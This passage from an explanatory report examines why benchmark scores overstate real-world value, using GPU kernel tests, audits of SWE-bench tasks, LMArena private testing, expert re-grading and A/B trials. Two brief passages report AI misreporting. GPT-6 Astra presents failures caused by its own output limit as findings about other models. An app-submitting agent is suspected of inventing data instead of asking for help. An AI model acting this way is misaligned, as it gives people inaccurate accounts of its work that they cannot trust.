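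Cost per solved task can mislead if failures are expensive. Suppose agent X costs $1 per task and succeeds on 60% of tasks, while agent Y costs $4 and succeeds on 80%. X costs $1.67 per success and Y costs $5, so X looks cheaper. But if a person has to spend $20 fixing each failure, the average task costs $9 with X and $8 with Y. Y is cheaper overall whenever a failure costs more than $15 to fix.

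### Code that runs faster alone and slower in the full model

Speed and cost measurements are benchmark results too, and they can fail to hold in deployment. The clearest evidence comes from kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor (GPU). Language models can now write kernels, and benchmarks score these kernels by how much faster they run than existing code.

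In August 2026, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4LLM*, described a convolution layer, a standard part of image-recognition networks, that an AI agent had rewritten. Tested alone, the new layer was substantially faster than the old one. Inside the complete network, it made the whole network slower. The difference came from where the data were when the layer started:

1. A GPU has a large main memory and a smaller, faster store called a cache. On Nvidia's A100, main memory delivers about 2 terabytes a second and the main cache about 6, according to Singh and colleagues.
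2. The isolated test gave the layer newly created random inputs. These were not in the cache, so the layer had to fetch them from main memory.
3. The new code accessed memory in a way that suited slow fetching, so it beat the old code.
4. In the complete network, the previous layer had just produced the inputs, and they were still in the cache.
5. The old code could now fetch its data quickly as well, and the new code lost its advantage.

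An example with invented figures shows how a speed advantage can become a slowdown. A layer needs 24 megabytes of input, and a rewritten version hides half of the loading time but adds 4 microseconds of preparation. The other calculations are the same in both versions.

| | Loading time | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested alone, data in main memory | 12 µs | 12 µs | 6 + 4 = 10 µs |
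| In the network, data in the cache | 4 µs | 4 µs | 2 + 4 = 6 µs |

The new code is 1.2 times as fast in the isolated test but takes 50% longer in the network.

A fair test has to put the data where the full model would put them. Emptying the cache before every test would not ensure this, because the test of the convolution layer was misleading with an empty cache. Leaving data in the cache can also mislead. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce published kernel speedups on a different Nvidia chip. When the researchers emptied the cache before timing, every kernel ran at between 0.93 and 1.07 times the speed of the standard code. The cache was not the only reason the differences were so small, since one of the standard kernels already used the same kind of optimisation as the kernel it was compared with.

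In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on a larger scale. They had five AI agents spend 6,900 agent-hours rewriting kernels from 11 models, then compared the results with the code that companies use in production. Four of the agents achieved average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times when the kernels ran in isolation, but no agent averaged more than 1.25 times in complete models. OpenAI's Codex averaged between 1.6 and 2.9 times in isolation, depending on the size of the component, but its first set of kernels slowed complete models to 0.96 times their original speed.

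Only 22 of 110 attempts to put an agent's winning kernels into a model unchanged ran correctly. Kernels also interfered with each other. Of 71 rewritten layers that had won in isolation, 26 gave wrong results when the smaller kernels inside them were also written by agents. These failures are a measure of the entanglement that Sculley and the other Google engineers had described from experience.

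Oliaro and colleagues built a leaderboard that takes reliability into account. It multiplies the speedup in complete models by a correctness score and by the share of models that work, averaged across types of model. This reverses the order of two agents:

| | Claude Code | KDA |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of whole layers in isolation | 4.74× | 3.05× |
| Models that worked, out of 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Speedup in complete models | 1.09× | 1.13× |
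| Leaderboard score | 0.35 | 1.11 |

KDA runs the same Claude model but adds planning and review steps. Those steps hardly affected speed, but they produced kernels that people could use.

Even a kernel that keeps its full speedup may do little for the whole system. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, apply a standard formula:

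share of time saved = Σ sᵢ (1 − 1/σᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of running time that operation i takes, and σᵢ is its speedup. Kernel benchmarks measure only σᵢ. The median successful kernel in their main test was 1.235 times as fast as the best existing code. If an operation takes 40% of the running time, that speedup saves 7.6% of the total, but if it takes 3%, the saving is 0.6%. In a language model with 70 billion parameters, operations that experts had not already heavily optimised took only 8.9% of the running time, so even perfect kernels for all of them could save no more than that. In a recommendation model, the share was 58.2%.

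Isolated tests are still useful for screening candidates quickly. Zeng and colleagues used them this way, but accepted a kernel only if it also passed a test inside the complete model. All ten language models they tested ran faster, by an average of 3.9 times on the A100. However, the baseline was PyTorch, the standard machine learning library, in its basic mode. Against attention code written by experts, their kernels were competitive only in some settings. The choice of baseline can decide the result. When *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) let PyTorch use a faster number format, none of seven leading language models produced kernels that beat it on average.

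### Costs that fall and costs that need not

A gain that is too expensive to deploy today may soon be affordable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the score. It also cites a study that estimated that costs fell 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold for another.

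If computing for the leaf ensemble became ten times cheaper in a year, the yearly computing bill would fall from $90,000 to $9,000. The break-even value would fall only from $6.00 to $4.38, because installation and upkeep would still cost $210,000 a year. Another year at the same rate would lower it to $4.22, and cheaper computing could never bring it below $4.20. An agent that makes thousands of model calls per task and needs little upkeep would benefit far more. LATS costs 50 times as much as warming. At the same rate, its cost would fall to about warming's starting cost in 20 months, although warming would have become cheaper too.

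Some of these savings come from newer, smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer GPU lag the frontier by a year or less. To get these savings, a company has to replace its model, which means integrating and testing the new one and perhaps setting new cut-offs.

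The cost of checking a model's answers depends on people's time. If checking each answer takes $2 worth of a person's time, cutting the model's price per answer from 30 cents to almost nothing lowers the total by only 13%. Better models might need less checking, but a high benchmark score doesn't establish that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models on Epoch's own staff's work. None of the models, including the two that topped Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it sets for employees.

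Integration may become cheaper as agents take over more of it. Zeng and colleagues' system already installs and tests its kernels automatically. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store in about 45 minutes, for $25. The agent then spent about $975 checking the status of Apple's review over ten days. The researchers think changes to the agent's software could cut the total cost tenfold. But people had to step in five times, partly because Apple blocks automated clicks on its two-factor login screen. The researchers also suspect their instructions encouraged the agent to invent data instead of asking for help, so a careful developer would need to read the submission forms before sending them.

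The developer also remains responsible for whatever the agent submits. Sculley and the other Google engineers cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because old experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Cheaper computing would not have reduced that loss. It may even increase the risk of similar failures, since teams that can afford to test and abandon more models may leave more old code behind.

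## Audits of language-model benchmarks: leaked answers, faulty tests and expert re-grading

A company weighing a new model's benefit against its cost usually has to estimate the benefit from published scores, so errors in the scores affect the decision. Contest organisers can hide their test data, but most language-model benchmarks are public, so a model may have learned the answers in training. Many benchmarks also rely on automatic graders, which can fail good work or pass poor work. Researchers look for these problems by reading individual tasks, questioning models about them, or having experts re-grade the same work. Some of the most detailed audits concern software engineering.

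### How SWE-bench Verified grades a fix

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source projects in the programming language Python. It starts with an issue, a message in which someone reports a fault or asks for a change. The project's developers have already resolved the issue, and their solution, the gold patch, came with tests to confirm that it worked. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, then writes its own fix. It never sees the tests. The grader runs two sets of them:

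1. Tests that fail on the old code and pass once a fix has resolved the issue.
2. Tests that pass both before and after the repair, which catch damage to the rest of the program.

A fix counts as correct only if it passes every test.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issues were vague or the tests accepted only one of several good solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had three expert engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers routinely quoted the new score when they released a model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

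### Tests that reject correct fixes

The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). About 49 tasks had tests that were too narrow and required irrelevant details of the original solution. About 26 had tests that were too wide and checked for things the issue didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

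One of the narrow tests concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request to show data types in the tool's diagrams. The developers' solution happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its solution.

A task from the mathematics library SymPy has the opposite fault. The developers' solution fixed three separate issues with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one, about a missing root of an equation. Models often fix the missing root and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

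The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible and every other task were sound, a model could earn at most 418 out of 500 by skill, or 83.6%. A higher score would need another explanation. This ceiling is approximate because OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model could guess a name like `get_annotation`.

The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked tasks that a strong model found hard. The other 362 tasks may have different faults. A test that o3 passed consistently can't be rejecting every correct fix, but it might be accepting incomplete ones.

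An earlier estimate, in Brand and Denain's (2025) report for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, was much lower. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, judged 14 invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's engineers found more faulty tasks than that in the 138 tasks alone. They examined more tasks and judged a larger share of them flawed, 59% against 35%. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much a competent programmer should infer from the surrounding code. Brand and Denain had tried to be strict, and thought a looser standard would bring their estimate closer to 5%.

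### Answers the models had already seen

SWE-bench's projects are public, and developers train language models on public code. Brand and Denain had already rated the risk of contamination as high. Half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 supplied this missing detail from memory of the project's history, and its written reasoning mentions that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

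To check more widely, the auditors had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw them out. A separate model judged how much task-specific information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. In one case, given only a task's ID number and a request for its text and solution, Gemini reproduced a correction to the pattern that Django uses to check usernames, along with the line numbers where the change belonged.

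This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it does not show how many points they gained as a result. A model that can recite a solution after persistent questioning may not use it when it sees the issue in a test. However, OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, because they had information missing from the problem descriptions.

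Contamination and faulty tests can therefore combine to make two models tie on the leaderboard when one is better at the correctly graded tasks. Suppose models M and N each pass 400 of the 500 tasks, for a score of 80%. M passes none of the 82 flawed tasks, so it has solved 400 of the other 418, or 96%. N passes 31 of the flawed tasks by remembering leaked details, so it has solved only 369 of the other 418, or 88%.

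### The replacement and its faults

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks from public and private projects. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

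OpenAI then audited the new benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. In one review, AI agents ran each task's tests and read its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task, and their verdicts marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

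Broken tasks can raise or lower the score. Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading task descriptions make good fixes fail. Tests with low coverage check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%.

A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken tasks. If it passed all 249, it passed only 338 of the sound ones.

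| | Fewest passes on broken tasks | Most passes on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks passed, out of 249 | 105 | 249 |
| Sound tasks passed, out of 482 | 482 | 338 |
| Success rate on sound tasks | 100% | 70% |

The score could therefore reflect any success rate between 70% and 100% on the sound tasks. Neither extreme is likely, but two models with the same score could differ considerably in how well they write software.

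Low coverage cannot explain all the passes on broken tasks. The engineers counted it as the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the 105 passes came from tasks with a different main fault. Most of these other faults should make good fixes fail. Under the agents' lower counts, at least 26 passes still came from such tasks. The model may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered them from training. The reviewers may also have labelled some tasks broken that a capable programmer could solve.

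Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. If two models fail the same impossible tasks, both scores fall equally and the gap between them stays the same. The gap is distorted, however, if one model has seen more of the answers.

### Choosing which model to enter

A leaderboard can avoid fixed answers altogether. On Chatbot Arena, run by an organisation called LMArena, visitors type any request they like, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports teams, converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale:

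P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

Here S_A and S_B are the scores of models A and B. A lead of 50 points means A wins about 57% of its contests with B. New requests arrive every day, so no model can memorise an answer key, but a developer can still choose which version of its model to show.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on two million LMArena contests and 243 models. They found that LMArena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They traced ten private versions tested between January and March 2025 to Google and 27 to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, but found none from academic laboratories.

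Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, even if every vote is honest. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but report inconsistent results. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

Their experiments on the live leaderboard are easier to interpret. They entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

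The first result is what chance would produce. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that margin is for a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high. A larger gain would require real differences in how much voters like the versions.

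If the versions do differ, part of the gain is real. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 11. The top version would then score about 46 points above the average, and about 35 of those points would reflect a real preference among voters. Testing several versions and releasing the most popular is ordinary product development, but it is unfair to compare the winner's score with that of a company that could enter only one version.

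A high leaderboard score also can't become a deployed improvement unless the model that earned it is released. Singh and colleagues point out that the model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one available to the public. Meta, for example, entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, and released a different version.

Access to voters' requests gave some developers a further advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena. When the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures of examples, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set whose results closely match the Arena's. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Such a gain would persist in later Arena votes but might disappear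 with users who ask for different things.

Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's models unusually rarely, and they asked LMArena about this in November 2024. The next month LMArena published a policy that promised consistent treatment, but the researchers still saw differences. They recommend that LMArena publish every score, including those for private versions, and set a public limit on private testing, for example three versions at a time.

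### What maintainers would accept

Even a sound automatic test covers only part of what a software project needs. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, also care whether a fix is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact. A study published in March 2026 compared maintainers' decisions with SWE-bench Verified's automatic grades. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-generated fixes for 95 of its 500 issues. The fixes came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025.

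The maintainers reviewed each fix on GitHub, as they would a real submission, and either accepted it or requested changes. They knew that people had written some of the fixes, but not which ones. The blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might have recognised an old solution or the style of an AI model.

Reviewers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, the researchers included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% received an adjusted score of 50%.

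On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grades. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 fixes. The 68% has a standard error of about seven points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would then have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. The study's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

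Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting fixes that had passed the tests. Some did not resolve the issue or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus wrote fewer fixes that failed the tests and more that failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus in quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

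A rejection for poor style is much less serious than one for code that doesn't work. The models also had only one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after review. The researchers therefore do not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and think better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks, although the researchers told them that the fixes had passed tests and asked them not to penalise AI fixes for lacking new tests.

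The study provides only weak evidence about the rate of progress. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic grade, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend was reversed for scikit-learn. More recent models might also do better than any in the study.

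In their main analysis, the researchers assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that had failed the tests. They checked 31 such fixes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed. This result and OpenAI's count of 82 flawed tasks can both hold, because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, while the maintainers judged whether particular rejected fixes were correct, and an incorrect fix can also fail a flawed test. The 27 issues were also not a random sample and came from only three projects.

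### Shorter requests from real users

The issues in SWE-bench also contain more detail than developers usually give a coding agent. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated the problem and added little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. Most of the benchmark tasks also included how to reproduce the fault, what the program should do instead, or which software version the reporter was using.

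To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 tasks from the two benchmarks in the style of real requests and removed the details that users usually leave out. A long report might shrink to something like "this crashes on empty input—fix it." The code and the tests stayed the same. All seven models that they tried solved fewer tasks, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. The four that had scored highest on the original tasks, apart from a near-tie for fourth place, did as follows:

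| Model | Original tasks solved | Sparse tasks solved | Cost per sparse task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 3.2 cents |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 16.1 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 1.3 cents |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 6.5 cents |

MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second. Its half-point lead over Qwen3.7 Plus is too small to show that MiMo is better, but a buyer who followed the original ranking would have paid about two and a half times as much for no visible benefit.

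Kim and colleagues found that the most valuable information in a bug report was a statement of what the program should do. Removing it lowered the success rate of the four models they tested for this by an average of eight points. Removing the reason for wanting a new feature lowered the rate by about 3.4 points. The informal style, missing steps to reproduce a fault and missing details of the user's software made little difference. Users could therefore recover much of the loss by adding a sentence that states the expected behavior or the reason for the feature, or an agent could ask for this information before it starts work.

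Some of the drop may come from the grading. The tests still require the behaviour described in the original issue, even when the shortened request no longer mentions it. If a program crashes on empty input, one model might make it return an empty list and another add an error message. A user could be happy with either, but the tests may accept only one. OpenAI counted similarly incomplete descriptions as faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Kim and colleagues also did not test the strongest models, and each model had to work from a single message, whereas a real user could have answered a question or corrected a wrong guess.

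### Work judged by an employer's standards

Experts can also grade work that has no automatic test. Epoch AI's staff graded models on tasks from their own jobs, from designing graphics to planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

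The graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. That does not mean they could do 65% of the work, because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes, and the criteria they met may have been the easy ones.

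One of the mistakes would have misled any reader who trusted the report. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although the output limit had caused them.

The October average excludes a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues had removed because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep dropping tasks once models can do them, the average can stay low while the models take over more of the work.

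In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, on Epoch's work. Even the two models that ranked highest on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, fell short of the standard for employees.

An overall index can also hide differences between models, because strength in one field offsets weakness in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two earlier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by 166 to 164 and scored a record 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. A company that wants a model for programming would gain little from the lead in mathematics.

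Epoch's results may not apply to other employers, because the October round had only 11 tasks, all drawn from Epoch's own work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it poor at software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. An employer whose work resembles neither set of tasks would learn more from testing the models on its own work.

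### Progress behind an unreliable score

A faulty benchmark can still give good evidence of progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best model's passes rose from 170 to 587 in eight months, an increase of 417. Even if the first model passed none of the 249 broken tasks and the later one passed them all, the later model would still have passed 168 more sound tasks, over a third of all the sound tasks. Some of that gain could come from contamination, but OpenAI found little of it in this benchmark. The models almost certainly became much better at programming, though the score doesn't show exactly how good they are.

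The maintainers' decisions also indicate progress, but less clearly. The researchers estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeded half the time. By the automatic tests, this rose from 4 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50 minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. By the maintainers' standards, it rose from 2 minutes to 8. These estimates are rough, and GPT-5 was also at 2 minutes by the maintainers' standards, although it is more than a year newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

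Errors in a benchmark can also make models look worse than they are. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) announced a second version, on which models showed a significant increase in mathematical ability. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements, the corrections raised all models' scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Someone who used the old version to choose a model would probably have made much the same choice, but would have underestimated the model's mathematical ability.

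## Randomised trials and records of systems in use

A randomised trial directly tests whether a system makes its users better off, which an audit of how well a model does on sound tasks cannot establish. The trial gives the system to people chosen at random and compares their results with those of people who go without it. If the trial also counts costs, it tests all four conditions at once. Websites run many such trials because they can automatically assign visitors to groups and record what they do.

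### Why stored data can mislead

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe how Netflix runs its A/B tests. The company randomly assigns members to groups for two to six months. One group keeps the current recommendation algorithm, and each of the others gets a different version. Netflix then compares how much each group watches and how many members cancel. Cancellations matter most to a subscription business, but small differences in them are hard to detect. If about half the members in a test stay, detecting the difference between retention rates of 50.05% and 49.95% requires roughly 2 million members per group.

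Netflix engineers screen most ideas offline first. Each candidate algorithm ranks the catalogue without data from the last two days, and scores well if it puts the videos that members watched in those two days near the top. This assumes that members would have watched the same things whatever Netflix had recommended. Suppose the current algorithm showed a member films A, B and C, and the member watched B. A new algorithm that would have put film D first gets no credit for it, even if the member would have liked D more, because the current algorithm never showed it. Stored data therefore favour algorithms that resemble the current one.

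Human judgement is also an unreliable guide to which system will do better in use. Netflix compared two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. People tend to prefer the list that includes the original version of the series, but the other list, which leaned towards popular titles, did better in an A/B test.

A/B tests can mislead too. A new row of suggestions may take viewing from other rows without increasing the total. Existing members may also explore a changed page just because it is new, so Netflix prefers to test on new members. When a test shows fewer cancellations but no increase in viewing, the company repeats it, and the drop in cancellations usually disappears.

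### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

By 2019 the travel site Booking.com had about 150 successful machine learning models in use. The Morning Paper's *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), which summarises the company's own paper, reports that these projects tended to bring higher returns than successful projects without machine learning. This is good evidence that models can benefit a business, but it does not show how many projects failed, because the comparison covers only successful ones.

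The company also checked whether better offline scores led to better business results. *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Motohashi, 2019) reproduces the paper's description of the method, in which each comparison set a new model against one that had already proved its value in a randomised trial. The researchers recorded the new model's relative improvement offline and the relative change in a business metric, such as the conversion rate (the share of visitors who book).

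Data Science Central's *Surprise* found that larger offline gains did not go with larger business gains across 23 comparisons (correlation −0.1). With so few comparisons, a standard calculation gives a 90% confidence interval from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a weak positive relationship is still possible. Random variation in the business results also pulls the correlation towards zero. Every old model already worked, so the result applies to improving existing models, not to introducing a first one.

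Booking.com's researchers offer four explanations for why a better model may not improve a product. Three of them are that the product may have little value left to gain, that customers may find very accurate predictions unsettling, and that the model may over-optimise a proxy metric such as clicks. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on screen, which encouraged clicks, but customers then had too many similar hotels to compare and booked less.

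The remaining explanation is that the old and new models often agree. In Motohashi's example, the old model is right 80% of the time. The new one corrects half of the old model's errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases, so accuracy rises to 85% but the models differ for only 15% of users. A test that would need 10,000 users if the change affected everyone needs about 444,000 if it affects 15% and the analysis includes everyone, because the average effect is only 15% as large. Booking.com analyses only the users for whom the models disagree, which would reduce the total number of users needed to about 67,000.

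Some tests also measure the effect of the delay a model adds. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site, a 30% increase in delay lowered conversion by about 0.5%. A large model that slows the site can therefore lose bookings even if its predictions are good. To separate the effect of the delay from that of the predictions, the company uses three groups: one without the model, one for which the model runs but its output stays hidden, and one that sees the output. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of the delay, and comparing the last two measures the value of the predictions.

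Booking.com has kept adding models. InfoQ (2026) reports that by 2024 the company's platform ran more than 480 and made 400 billion predictions a day, with a delay under 20 milliseconds.

### When offline gains carry over

Netflix had a similar experience with deep learning. In *Deep learning for recommender systems*, Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues report that some large offline gains disappeared in A/B tests and that a few models did worse than the ones they were meant to replace. They attribute this partly to proxy metrics, because Netflix wants to increase members' long-term satisfaction but trains its models on short-term behaviour such as plays. The difference between the two may not matter for a simple model, which fits that behaviour only loosely, but a more powerful model can fit it so closely that its recommendations move away from what members want.

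The training data also reflected Netflix's own earlier recommendations, since people are more likely to play what a page shows prominently. Netflix dealt with this by adding a little randomness to its recommendations and by training on videos that members had found through search. It also revised its offline metrics after each round of online tests. Deep learning eventually brought large improvements both offline and online.

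Much of the improvement came from giving the models more information. When the data recorded only which member had watched which video, well-tuned simple models remained competitive. In one test, giving a model the exact time of each play instead of a time category improved an offline ranking metric by more than 30 percentage points. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) describes the same sequence. Airbnb's first neural network used the same inputs as the old model and did not increase bookings, but later versions brought substantial gains.

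At IKEA, a product-search model's gain shrank with each test that came closer to real customer use. In *Negative Data Mining for Contrastive Learning in Dense Retrieval at IKEA.com*, Agapaki and Gill (2026) trained the model on difficult wrong answers, such as a black sofa for the search "white sofa". They tested it first on searches written by a language model, then on real searches from the Canadian site, and finally in a two-week A/B test.

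| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial searches: relevant products found in top 10 | 44.9% | 49.1% |
| Real searches: relevant products found in top 10 | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Artificial searches: top 10 in the right category | 76.5% | 80.8% |
| Real searches: top 10 in the right category | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| A/B test: clicks and additions to the basket | – | No significant difference |

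The artificial searches were too specific. Each matched products in 1.7 categories on average, compared with 12.5 for real searches. The second condition, that a gain survive distribution shift, had therefore partly failed before the online test began. Agapaki and Gill explain the A/B result by customers' habits. Nearly 45% of searches are broad, such as "desk", and the old model already handled these well. For 67% of promoted popular searches, most sessions end without a click. But the A/B test covered only searches of three or more words, so these figures poorly represent the customers tested. Agapaki and Gill acknowledge that this restriction also limited the test's statistical power. The new model may have made no difference, or one too small to detect.

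The best evidence that offline scores can predict online results comes from Amazon, where Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models for *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* They used interleaving, which shows a customer one list that mixes both models' results and records which model's products the customer buys. In 101 pairs, one model clearly sold more. The best offline metrics gave the better-selling model the higher score in 97% of those pairs and in 94% of all 114.

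One of those metrics, NDCG, gives more credit to products near the top of the list. A purchased product in position j earns 1/log₂(1 + j) points, so first place earns 1 and third place earns 0.5. NDCG then divides the total by the best score any ordering could achieve. The choice of labels mattered more than the formula. When Wang and colleagues replaced recorded purchases with estimated probabilities of purchase, agreement on the 101 pairs fell to between 66% and 78%.

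Amazon's result and Booking.com's are compatible. Wang and colleagues at Amazon asked only which model was better, whereas Booking.com's researchers asked whether a larger offline gain meant a larger business gain. Amazon's best offline metrics also counted purchases, the behaviour it measured online, and most of its pairs of models differed enough for one to win clearly.

### Experienced programmers who expected to save time

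How much a programming assistant helps depends partly on the skill and habits of the person using it. In 2025 METR, the AI-evaluation nonprofit that also ran the study of maintainers' decisions, published a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from large projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

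Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Lobentanzer (2026) notes in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* that outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

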